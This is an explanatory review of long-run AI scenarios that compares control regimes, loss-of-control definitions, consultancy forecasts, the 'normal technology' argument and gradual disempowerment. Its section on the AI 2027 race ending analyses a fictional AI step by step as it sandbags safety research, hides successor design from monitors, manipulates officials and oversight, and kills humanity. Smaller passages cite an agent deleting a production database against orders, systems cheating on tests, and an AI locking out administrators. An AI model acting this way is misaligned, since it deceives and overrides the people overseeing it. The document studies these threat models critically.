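# Long-run scenarios for advanced AI: growth, work, space and values with and without human control

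## What is a long-run AI scenario, and what does it mean for humans to be in control?

A long-run AI scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way artificial intelligence (AI) could change the world over several decades, for example up to 2050. Academics, think tanks, government bodies and forecasting groups write them. Some describe a world much like today's with better software, others describe an economy that machines run almost alone, and a few end with human extinction. The outcomes differ mainly because the writers assume different things about how capable AI becomes, whether people can still overrule it and, if so, which people can.

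### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A scenario is a possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios in 2025, including one in which AI capabilities plateau, one in which companies consolidate power and one in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The think tank wanted to show which policy problems follow from which assumptions, and it did not say which scenario was most likely.

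A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome, and people can later score it against what happened. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Globaïa's *How It Could Go*, an interactive map of AI futures, includes both numbers. They are old for this field and serve here only as an example of a forecast.

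A recommended plan describes a future its writers want people to bring about. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay the most powerful systems by a decade. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

These categories blur in practice. Semafor described the same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, as a gloomy prediction, and the group itself now regards it as forecasting. Yet each specific event in a long story makes the whole story less likely to come true, so it seems fairer to judge such a text by its general direction than by its dates and characters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes forecasting, which predicts from past and present data, from scenario planning, which develops plausible futures to study how risks would arise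 in them.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do practically all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically every task. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, describes it as general intelligence far beyond human level. Neither definition specifies what goals such a system would have or who would command it.

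The step from the first to the second could be short if AI systems take over AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. The Centre for Future Generations warns that this loop could compress years of advances into months and outstrip human oversight. Rapidly accelerating progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. Economists call one possible consequence explosive growth, which often means that output grows by 30% a year or more. They also track the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

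Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. Training can fail to achieve this in ordinary ways. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed there.

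Alignment and control overlap but are different. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that fully shares its developers' aims would stay controllable. Strong enough safeguards might also restrain a system that does not share those aims. But calling an AI "aligned" doesn't specify whose aims it shares. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator, but that doesn't protect anyone else.

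### What control means

Official definitions mostly concern control over the AI itself, but they differ on how severe a loss of control must be to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

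The choice between these definitions affects which cases count as loss of control. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test. Read literally, the European wording covers this case because the user has failed to direct the system reliably. But the user can still stop the system, so the case falls outside any definition under which control must be impossible to regain.

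Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that both kinds of definition start in the wrong place. People care about control over AI because they care about getting food, shelter and company, and a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a great harvest. They therefore define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes four things:

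- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and acting;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate parts, whether people or machines, whose own goals fit the larger one.

AI could damage any of these without gaining power itself. For example, a flood of machine-written text could weaken a government's control by leaving it unable to tell whether its policies work. This definition is so wide that it does not single out anything new about AI, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time.

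Control also depends on how much latitude a system has. Uuk and colleagues use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it adds common sense, and under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it does what it predicts people would approve of, without waiting for a command. More latitude guards against disastrously literal readings of an order, but it also makes the system harder to predict and steer. Yampolskiy counts full delegation as loss of control. That seems too broad where people delegate a limited task and keep a working way to take it back.

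### Three questions and five regimes

A control regime specifies who or what makes the important decisions in a scenario. Three questions are enough to tell the main regimes apart.

*Can humans correct or stop the systems?* Having an off switch does not guarantee that they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. People are unlikely to turn off a system if doing so would also shut down hospitals and banks.

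Scenarios in which humans are in control differ in how many people share that control, and the same situation can leave one group in charge and another helpless. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) expected increasingly capable systems to give more influence to whoever has access to them, but left open whether this would make society more or less equal.

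*Can people undo the arrangement?* Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to last. Humans would fully control the AI in that case, so this question must be answered separately from whether humans control the AI.

| Regime | Can humans correct or stop the systems? | How many humans share the power? | Can people undo the arrangement? |
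|---|---|---|---|
| Broad human control | Yes | Many, through elections, courts, markets and the like | Yes |
| Control by a few | Yes, but only the few can | A government, a company or a small group | Outsiders may find it very hard |
| Deliberate handover | Where people kept a veto or a right of recall | Depends on who agreed to the transfer | Only if people kept a way to take the decisions back |
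| Gradual disempowerment | Less and less as dependence grows | Fewer and fewer, in the end perhaps nobody | Early on, and later at a rising cost |
| Takeover | No | None | Probably not |

In the last three rows, decisions move from people to machines. In a handover, somebody chooses this because they trust the systems. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government bit by bit, and nobody decides that humans should lose their influence. In a takeover, AI systems seize power abruptly and against human wishes. Loss of control here means that humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect the systems that shape their future. It covers takeover and the later stages of gradual disempowerment. A handover also becomes loss of control once people can no longer take back the decisions they handed over.

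The grouping helps organize the scenarios, but real cases can mix regimes. For example, the heads of one AI company might keep firm control of systems that everyone else has come to depend on. This would be control by a few as seen from inside the company, but close to gradual disempowerment for everyone outside it. Loss of control could also begin with a free choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that humans deliberately release highly agentic systems, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own.

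A regime also does not determine how well people live under it. Globaïa plots 34 futures on two axes, human control and human wellbeing, and finds that most of them involve surrendering control. This finding reflects which futures people have imagined and is very weak evidence of how likely humans are to surrender control.

### Tegmark's twelve futures

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, was an early attempt to sort futures by who is in charge. It sets out twelve "aftermath" scenarios. An accompanying survey asked readers who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and Tegmark urged them to ask what future they want before asking what will happen. The scenarios look ahead over millennia, so they work better as possible end states than as pictures of 2050. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, summarizes each in a sentence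 or two. Tegmark did not use the five regimes, and some of the placements below are debatable.

Egalitarian Utopia and Reversion both fit broad human control. In Egalitarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads (minds running on computers) share a world with a guaranteed income and no property. In Reversion, humanity avoids superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. Control by a few covers 1984, in which a human surveillance state bans certain AI research, and Enslaved God, in which humans confine a superintelligence and its inventions do good or harm depending on who controls it. If those controllers answered to the public, Enslaved God would count as broad human control.

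Three scenarios look like handovers, though they give the AI very different amounts of power. The Gatekeeper's only job is to prevent a second superintelligence, and it otherwise interferes as little as it can. The Benevolent Dictator runs all of society under strict rules that most people think are good. The Protector God steers events so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. The term "handover" fits this last scenario less well because, although its builders may have handed over power on purpose, nobody else can have consented to something they do not know about.

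Takeover scenarios are easy to classify because humans lose control. In the Conquerors scenario, AI gets rid of humanity by a method that humans do not understand. In the Zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps a few people alive, and they lament their fate.

Gradual disempowerment fits least well. Descendants roughly belongs here, since AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit and leave them feeling like proud parents. Libertarian Utopia does too, despite its name. Humans and superintelligences coexist there because of property rights, which seem to be the humans' only protection once the machines out-produce and out-think them. But neither scenario matches the process that Kulveit and co-authors described in 2025 and Chin and colleagues summarise, in which ordinary incentives pull the economy, culture and the state away from human preferences without anyone planning it.

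In the remaining scenario, Self-destruction, humanity kills itself by other means before it builds superintelligence. This scenario has no control regime because nobody is left to be in charge.

### Strict and bounded loss of control

Losing control could mean anything from a month of heavy economic losses to human extinction, and the *Loss of Control Playbook* offers terms for distinguishing these outcomes. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for passages that explained in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They then dropped every scenario too vague for an estimate of its economic damage, which left twelve, unrelated to Tegmark's twelve scenarios.

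They rated these on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Two boundaries then give three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. One example is a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from an American government risk assessment of 2011.
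- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. In one such scenario an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People do pull the systems offline in the end, though the AI resists and recovery is slow.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity dies out.

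Stix and colleagues count only the second and third as loss of control. They class eight of the twelve scenarios as bounded, including engineered pandemics, a large war and infrastructure failures, and the other four, all extinctions, as strict. This split reflects which scenarios people have described concretely enough to price, not how likely each kind is. Stix and colleagues note that extinction is unusually easy to price.

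A more awkward problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so their chart cannot show a harm that is severe but brief, or one that is mild but permanent. Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator is roughly the second kind, since most people are content but there may be no way back. It would not appear on the chart anyway, because the *Playbook* covers only harmful outcomes. Stix and colleagues also exclude gradual disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, though they acknowledge that people can lose control so gradually that nobody could say when it happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats a gradual onset as the most likely kind.

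## What would 2050 look like if AI stays an ordinary technology?

Some scenarios take it for granted that humans will stay in control of AI. In these futures, AI matters about as much as electricity or the internet did, and people, companies and governments still make the decisions. Growth may speed up or slow down, but it stays close to past rates. These futures differ mostly in their politics, such as whether governments cooperate and who gets the gains.

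### Four worlds from a consultancy

In *Beyond Tomorrow*, Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026) describe four possible worlds of 2050. They wrote the report for the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group, which sells strategy advice to large companies. The report is intended for chief executives and includes advice on how a firm could do well in each scenario.

Lang and colleagues picked 20 trends from a list of more than a hundred. They worked out several possible endpoints for the trends with uncertain outcomes, and built each world from endpoints that were consistent with each other. They then gave each world values for 20 indicators, intending the values to be plausible rather than precise.

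In *AI Abundance*, AI companies race ahead almost unregulated until a wave of cyberattacks, starting in 2032, knocks out hospitals, power grids and transport and affects more than a billion people. The turning point is a 2035 treaty in which governments agree that developers must disclose every model with more than 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and open it to auditors. Governments also create a global agency to enforce the rules. General-purpose robots arrive in 2041, and in 2045 the rich countries agree to give their citizens an income whether or not they have a job.

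In *Battling Blocs*, a tariff war in the late 2020s helps bring nationalist leaders to power. After cyberattacks on ports and power grids in 2033, these leaders cut their networks off from rival blocs, and the World Trade Organization closes two years later. *Climate Coalition* begins with floods in New York, Guangzhou and Singapore before 2030, which turn voters towards climate action. A club of industrial countries puts a price on carbon at home and on imports, and China and India join in 2040. In *Digital Darwinism*, AI research yields better treatments for pancreatic and lung cancer in the late 2020s. Some countries then advertise very light AI regulation to attract technology companies, and nearly all the others reconsider their own rules.

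| Measure | Today | AI Abundance | Battling Blocs | Climate Coalition | Digital Darwinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth per year, 25-year average | 3.4% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Size of the world economy in 2050 (2025 = 1) | – | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Hours per worker per year | 2,100 | 1,600 | 2,070 | 2,070 | 1,900 |
| Wealth held by the richest 1%, United States | 35% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 50% |
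| Wealth held by the richest 1%, China | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Trade as a share of world output | 57% | 55% | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| Share of countries that are democracies | 49% | 60% | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| Average happiness (0–10) | 5.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

The second row compounds the growth rates over 25 years. The other rows are Lang and colleagues' own figures.

Economic growth is a poor guide to how people fare in these scenarios. In Digital Darwinism, the world economy grows faster than it does today, yet extreme poverty rises from 8% to 12% of the population and people end up less happy than in any of the other three scenarios. In Climate Coalition, growth is only 2.5%, but extreme poverty halves. Fast productivity growth doesn't guarantee much shorter hours or secure work either. In AI Abundance, output per hour in rich countries rises by 5.7% a year, which would roughly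 quadruple it by 2050, and working hours worldwide fall by about a quarter. In Digital Darwinism, output per hour rises by 3.8% a year, still nearly twice today's rate, but hours fall by only about a tenth and many people depend on insecure gig work.

Similar cyberattacks hit infrastructure in the early 2030s in AI Abundance and Battling Blocs, the fastest- and slowest-growing of the four worlds. The attacks push governments into a treaty in AI Abundance but split the internet in Battling Blocs. The outcome depends on who is in power when the attacks come.

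Some details fit together less well. AI Abundance has more democracies than today, although its governments put stability ahead of individual liberty and restrict what people can post online. AI agents also run some companies with little or no human involvement. Lang and colleagues treat these companies as competitors that a client should prepare for, but do not ask who would answer for their decisions or what would happen to human control if much of the economy worked this way.

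### Why there is no singularity

Lang and colleagues leave out the singularity, by which they mean the point where AI exceeds human reasoning and starts improving itself in rapid cycles without people. They also leave out a future in which AI agents and robots replace most human labour. They call shocks such as the singularity "not very likely", and in their appendix they exclude "extreme, low-likelihood events that are incompatible with business planning".

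That phrase combines two different reasons. A chief executive may sensibly decline to plan for an event that no plan could survive, but this has no bearing on how likely the event is. Lang and colleagues give neither a probability for it nor an argument about its likelihood. In a web summary, BCG acknowledges that people such as Elon Musk predict exponential growth from AI and robots, but replies that "our analysis suggests it is not the most likely trajectory". Even if that is right, a future that isn't the most likely one can still deserve a scenario, and Lang and colleagues didn't choose their four worlds individually by likelihood.

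The published analysis relies heavily on the historical record. Its top growth rate of 5.0% is just above the highest 25-year average since 1850, the 4.8% reached in 1975. Defence spending in Battling Blocs rises to 7% of output, a little above the Cold War peak of 6.2%. A method that stretches past extremes slightly will tend to produce futures close to historical norms, whatever AI turns out to do. For comparison, explosive growth of 30% a year would multiply output about 700 times over the same 25 years. Lang and colleagues list Tom Davidson's 2021 study of whether AI could cause such growth among their sources, but they do not address its argument.

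The exclusion therefore looks assumed rather than argued. The boundary between plausible scenarios and shocks is also less clear than it sounds. AI Abundance, in which machines have displaced "much of what people used to do", counts as plausible, but machines replacing "most human labor" counts as a shock. Lang and colleagues do spend a page imagining how a singularity could upset AI Abundance, and they warn that the systems could be very difficult to turn off even if they did not go rogue. None of this affects the figures in the table.

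### An older attempt built around jobs

*Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018), from the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, starts from the narrower question of what people will do for a living. Each of its three scenarios divides a world workforce of 6 billion people differently. By comparison, about 3 billion people were employed early in the century.

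| Scenario | Employed | Self-employed | Informal economy | Unemployed or in transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's Complicated | 2 billion | 2 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Political/Economic Turmoil | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| If Humans Were Free | 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

AGI arrives in the 2030s in all three scenarios, so the technology does not explain their differences. In the Turmoil scenario, gridlocked governments fail to foresee how fast machines will replace workers, and they have no long-term plan when mass unemployment comes. In If Humans Were Free, automation lowers the cost of living until, from the mid-2030s, governments can afford to pay everyone a basic income. Closing tax havens covers 20% of the new cost, more than any other single source, and licences and taxes on robots cover 11%.

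On paper, the happiest scenario differs from the mixed one only because a billion people have moved from employment to self-employment and the last billion are relabeled as on their way there. Whether that is an improvement depends on the basic income. Many people in Digital Darwinism also do short-term work, and Lang and colleagues describe them as stressed and insecure.

The Millennium Project's scenarios fit this family of futures only in part. They feel ordinary because they focus mainly on how AGI affects the job market. But in the Turmoil scenario, some AGI evolves beyond human control and efforts to contain it fail. In If Humans Were Free, people depend on a superintelligence that they do not fully understand, which the text compares to depending on nature. Even the mixed scenario includes bioterrorism that kills at least 25 million people over 20 years.

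Some of its dates have already passed. The mixed scenario has a devastating world recession in 2021, and the Turmoil scenario has average worldwide unemployment passing 15–20% in the early 2020s. Neither happened. This is a reason not to read the later dates as a timetable, though it does not refute the scenarios, since they are not forecasts.

### The argument for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the argument that BCG's report lacks. They accept that AI could matter as much as electricity, but they say this would happen gradually, because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes anything, and each stage limits how fast it can spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations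 and laws adjust.

Safety concerns are one limit on the use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier catalogued about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for early warning.

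Organisations are also slow to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old for this field, but they show that many people can use a tool without relying on it for much of their work.

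Learning in the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but it has taken over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Testing drugs or economic policies on people is slow for the same reason. Finally, when machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Even if AI one day does everything people are now paid to do, there may be other paid work.

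Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI and to spend a growing share of their work on it. They would use familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers. In stock markets, circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too fast. Exchanges adopted them after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The case for continued human control rests on a distinction between capability and power, since a system may be able to do something that nobody has given it the access or authority to do.

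They also doubt that intelligence alone achieves as much as people fear. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where raw computation gives machines an overwhelming advantage. They make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

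### Replies, and the authors' update

The dispute continued a year later, when Thompson (2026) called it the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. One early objection, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), was that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) largely accept the point about social effects in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Mental health crises linked to chatbots surprised most observers, and the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not materialised. They explain that "normal" never meant predictable, and their case does not depend on AI progress stalling.

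Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disputes that people are already close to the ceiling at tasks like forecasting. He argues that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed to excel at such tasks, so there is no reason to think evolution reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that by human ability they always meant people with training, data and tools, including AI. That answers the biological point, but it makes their prediction that people will keep up with AI harder to test, because a human-AI team's win may not show that the humans kept up if the AI did most of the work.

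Alexander's more serious objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design. If that happened, the time people need to adapt might no longer slow change much. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

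This answer seems strong for medicine, law and government. It is weaker for software, where a computer can check much of the work, so AI can practise and get feedback more like AlphaZero than like a self-driving car. The electricity comparison also assumes old factories that need rebuilding, but a company that starts out with AI agents has nothing to rebuild. Lang and colleagues expect such companies to appear first in software development, digital marketing and algorithmic trading. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, which is the judgement in their case most likely to go out of date.

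They point out that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument is that AI will spread slowly. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Slow adoption would give people more time to build controls, but it would not show that the controls work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, since they think human choices leave very different futures open, so BCG's figures can't be treated as their view of 2050. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan went a little further in an interview and seemed to describe a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. The post objects that a system able to do this would be AGI or close to it, so "normal" is a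 strange word for it. Such delegation could also weaken human control, because a chief executive who follows the AI's advice on nearly everything can still overrule it but may no longer know enough about the business to tell when to do so.

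## How do scenarios describe the loss of human control?

In scenarios of lost control, whole societies come to depend on AI as a chief executive might depend on its advice. Control can then be lost abruptly or gradually. In the abrupt scenarios, AI systems with goals of their own exploit people's trust and then seize power. In the gradual ones, companies and governments replace people one task at a time until these institutions have little reason to serve people. Each causal step in both kinds of scenario depends on assumptions about AI, people or institutions.

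### From automated research to extinction

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of the abrupt route. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw out several drafts before reaching one they found plausible. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The order of events matters more than the dates for the argument about control. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and a series of OpenBrain systems numbered Agent-1 to Agent-5.

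OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and Agent-2 triples it. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and speeds progress up about fiftyfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for bottlenecks. Their Agent-3 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, only quadruple the pace, partly because each extra programmer helps less than the last. This step still depends on AI labour pushing research this far before a shortage of computing power stops it. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself, so the two accounts disagree from this first step.

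Hidden misalignment comes next. OpenBrain writes down the goals and rules its systems should follow but cannot install them directly. Training rewards Agent-4 mostly for success at difficult tasks and only a little for honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, training cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up inclined to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the rules much as a profit-minded executive treats regulation. For the scenario to reach a loss of control, training must produce goals that differ from the intended ones and are broad and lasting enough to make power useful. An AI that cheats on one task and then stops would not cause the later events. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their account of what happens inside such systems is partly speculation.

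Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4. But the evidence is circumstantial, the rival DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. This ending assumes that fear of a rival outweighs a serious but unproven warning. In the story's other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think it very plausible that nobody would catch such an AI.

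Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than follow OpenBrain's rules. To do this, it must solve a problem its makers failed to solve, which is how to give a more capable system a chosen goal. It must also hide this work from weaker AI monitors, and hundreds of thousands of copies must cooperate without revealing the plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that aligning a successor might be difficult, and give this as one reason an AI in Agent-4's position might try to escape instead.

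By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. Its advice is so good that officials who refuse it lose out to rivals who accept it. It also manages what evidence the oversight committee sees. Humans could probably still switch it off, so it avoids an open coup and mostly follows the rules. This step depends on AI being far better than people at office politics and at persuasion, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such advantage. It also depends on the people who can switch the AI off seeing no reason to do so.

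In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems convince Beijing of the same about the United States. Both governments open special zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulations do not apply. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, and their economy could double in about a year even without outside trade. The two countries then agree to replace their rival AIs with a single successor that is supposed to serve both, but the AIs design it to serve their own interests. This scenario requires industry to grow faster than any large economy has sustained, and governments to waive the rules that would slow it down. Once robots can run and expand industry, the AI no longer depends on human workers, and people lose their last practical means of controlling it.

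The final step is extinction. In 2030 the robot economy has spread until the remaining human areas are in its way, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This step assumes that the AI values human lives less than the space they take up. Someone could accept every earlier step but reject this assumption, and expect people to go on living comfortably under an AI they cannot remove, as they do in the story's 2029, when poverty is gone and the basic income is generous.

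Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible moment of human control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the AI in their scenario starts killing people. The killing is sudden, but the AI gains power earlier, mostly with human permission.

If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 21%. But other events could replace several of the steps and still lead to takeover. For example, the AI might go undetected, or it might escape instead of designing a successor. Takeover in general could therefore be much more likely than this exact sequence.

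### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI plotting to take it. The paper first explains why companies and states serve ordinary people as well as they do. Part of the reason is deliberate pressure, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that economies and governments have always depended on human work and thought, so they could not neglect people too badly for too long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it. One of the group later condensed the argument in a blog post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, predicting that these systems will serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful to them.

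Companies currently depend on people as both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff falls behind one that does not. The company can also copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Even the expectation of automation speeds up the process, because people stop training for an occupation that AI may soon take over, and employers then have fewer qualified people to choose from. Eventually companies no longer need people as workers, or as customers unless people get an income some other way.

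States need people to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, and, for the most part, to obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to this dependence. They point to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar revenue, as an example of what happens when the dependence weakens. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less need to listen to them. AI could weaken all these dependencies together. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages. Automated police and armies would not refuse an order or side with a crowd, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow.

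People might hope to use one part of society to protect themselves from another, for example by having the state redistribute the profits of automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this often just moves the problem, because a population that lives on state payments depends on the state's goodwill just as the state needs it less. One part of society can also influence another in harmful ways. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to oppose regulation. Culture, the third part of society in the argument, could also drift away from human interests once AI produces and spreads much of it.

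The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but a growing share of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) charts a compressed version of the severe case, in which AI spreads, takes over paid work and leaves people unable to pay for what they need to survive. The chart draws on an earlier description of gradual disempowerment, so it is not independent support. It suggests that protection would have to come more from how societies adopt AI and whether they meet people's basic needs than from fixing any single AI system.

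Kulveit and colleagues set no dates, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. He put most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's very pessimistic judgement.

The gradual route needs fewer surprising events than the race ending, but its premises are sweeping. It assumes that AI replaces people in nearly every role, and that attempts to stop the process keep failing in many countries for years. It also assumes that institutions serve people mainly because they need them, and much less because of law, habit or moral conviction.

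### Would people notice in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the last of these premises. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also push back. People respond to what they believe is happening as well as to what is happening. For example, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička expects that the approach of transformative AI could break up the existing order before the technology itself does, and he calls such a break a social singularity.

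Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues don't explain when resistance would succeed. They do discuss mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against AI with too much autonomy, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Each measure gives up some economic value, which gives companies a reason to evade it and may leave a cautious country poorer than a reckless one. International coordination could change these incentives. Jedlička's mechanisms include major social conflict, so they make a smooth loss of control less likely without making a good outcome more likely.

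*AI 2027* describes plenty of resistance. Ten thousand people protest in Washington, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The government responds by setting up the oversight committee, which votes to continue. Quick fixes then make the warning signs disappear without removing their cause. The story answers the objection that people would notice by showing that someone with authority must also find the evidence convincing and be willing to accept the downsides of acting on it.

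If humans lose control gradually, there may be no single warning to act on. Relative disempowerment could come with fast growth, less crime and better public services. Many people would reasonably welcome these changes, and a politician who proposed giving them up would struggle to win an election.

### Do votes and property still count?

Elections and property rights survive for a long time on both routes. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards would need more AI to check the answers. In *AI 2027*, leaders and managers still hold their positions in 2029, but their work is a kind of charade.

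This reply can be taken too far, because formal power matters as long as the machines depend on people to carry out decisions. In the story, Agent-5 holds back from a coup in 2027 because people with formal authority could still shut it down. Formal power becomes worthless only after the robot economy ends the machines' dependence on people.

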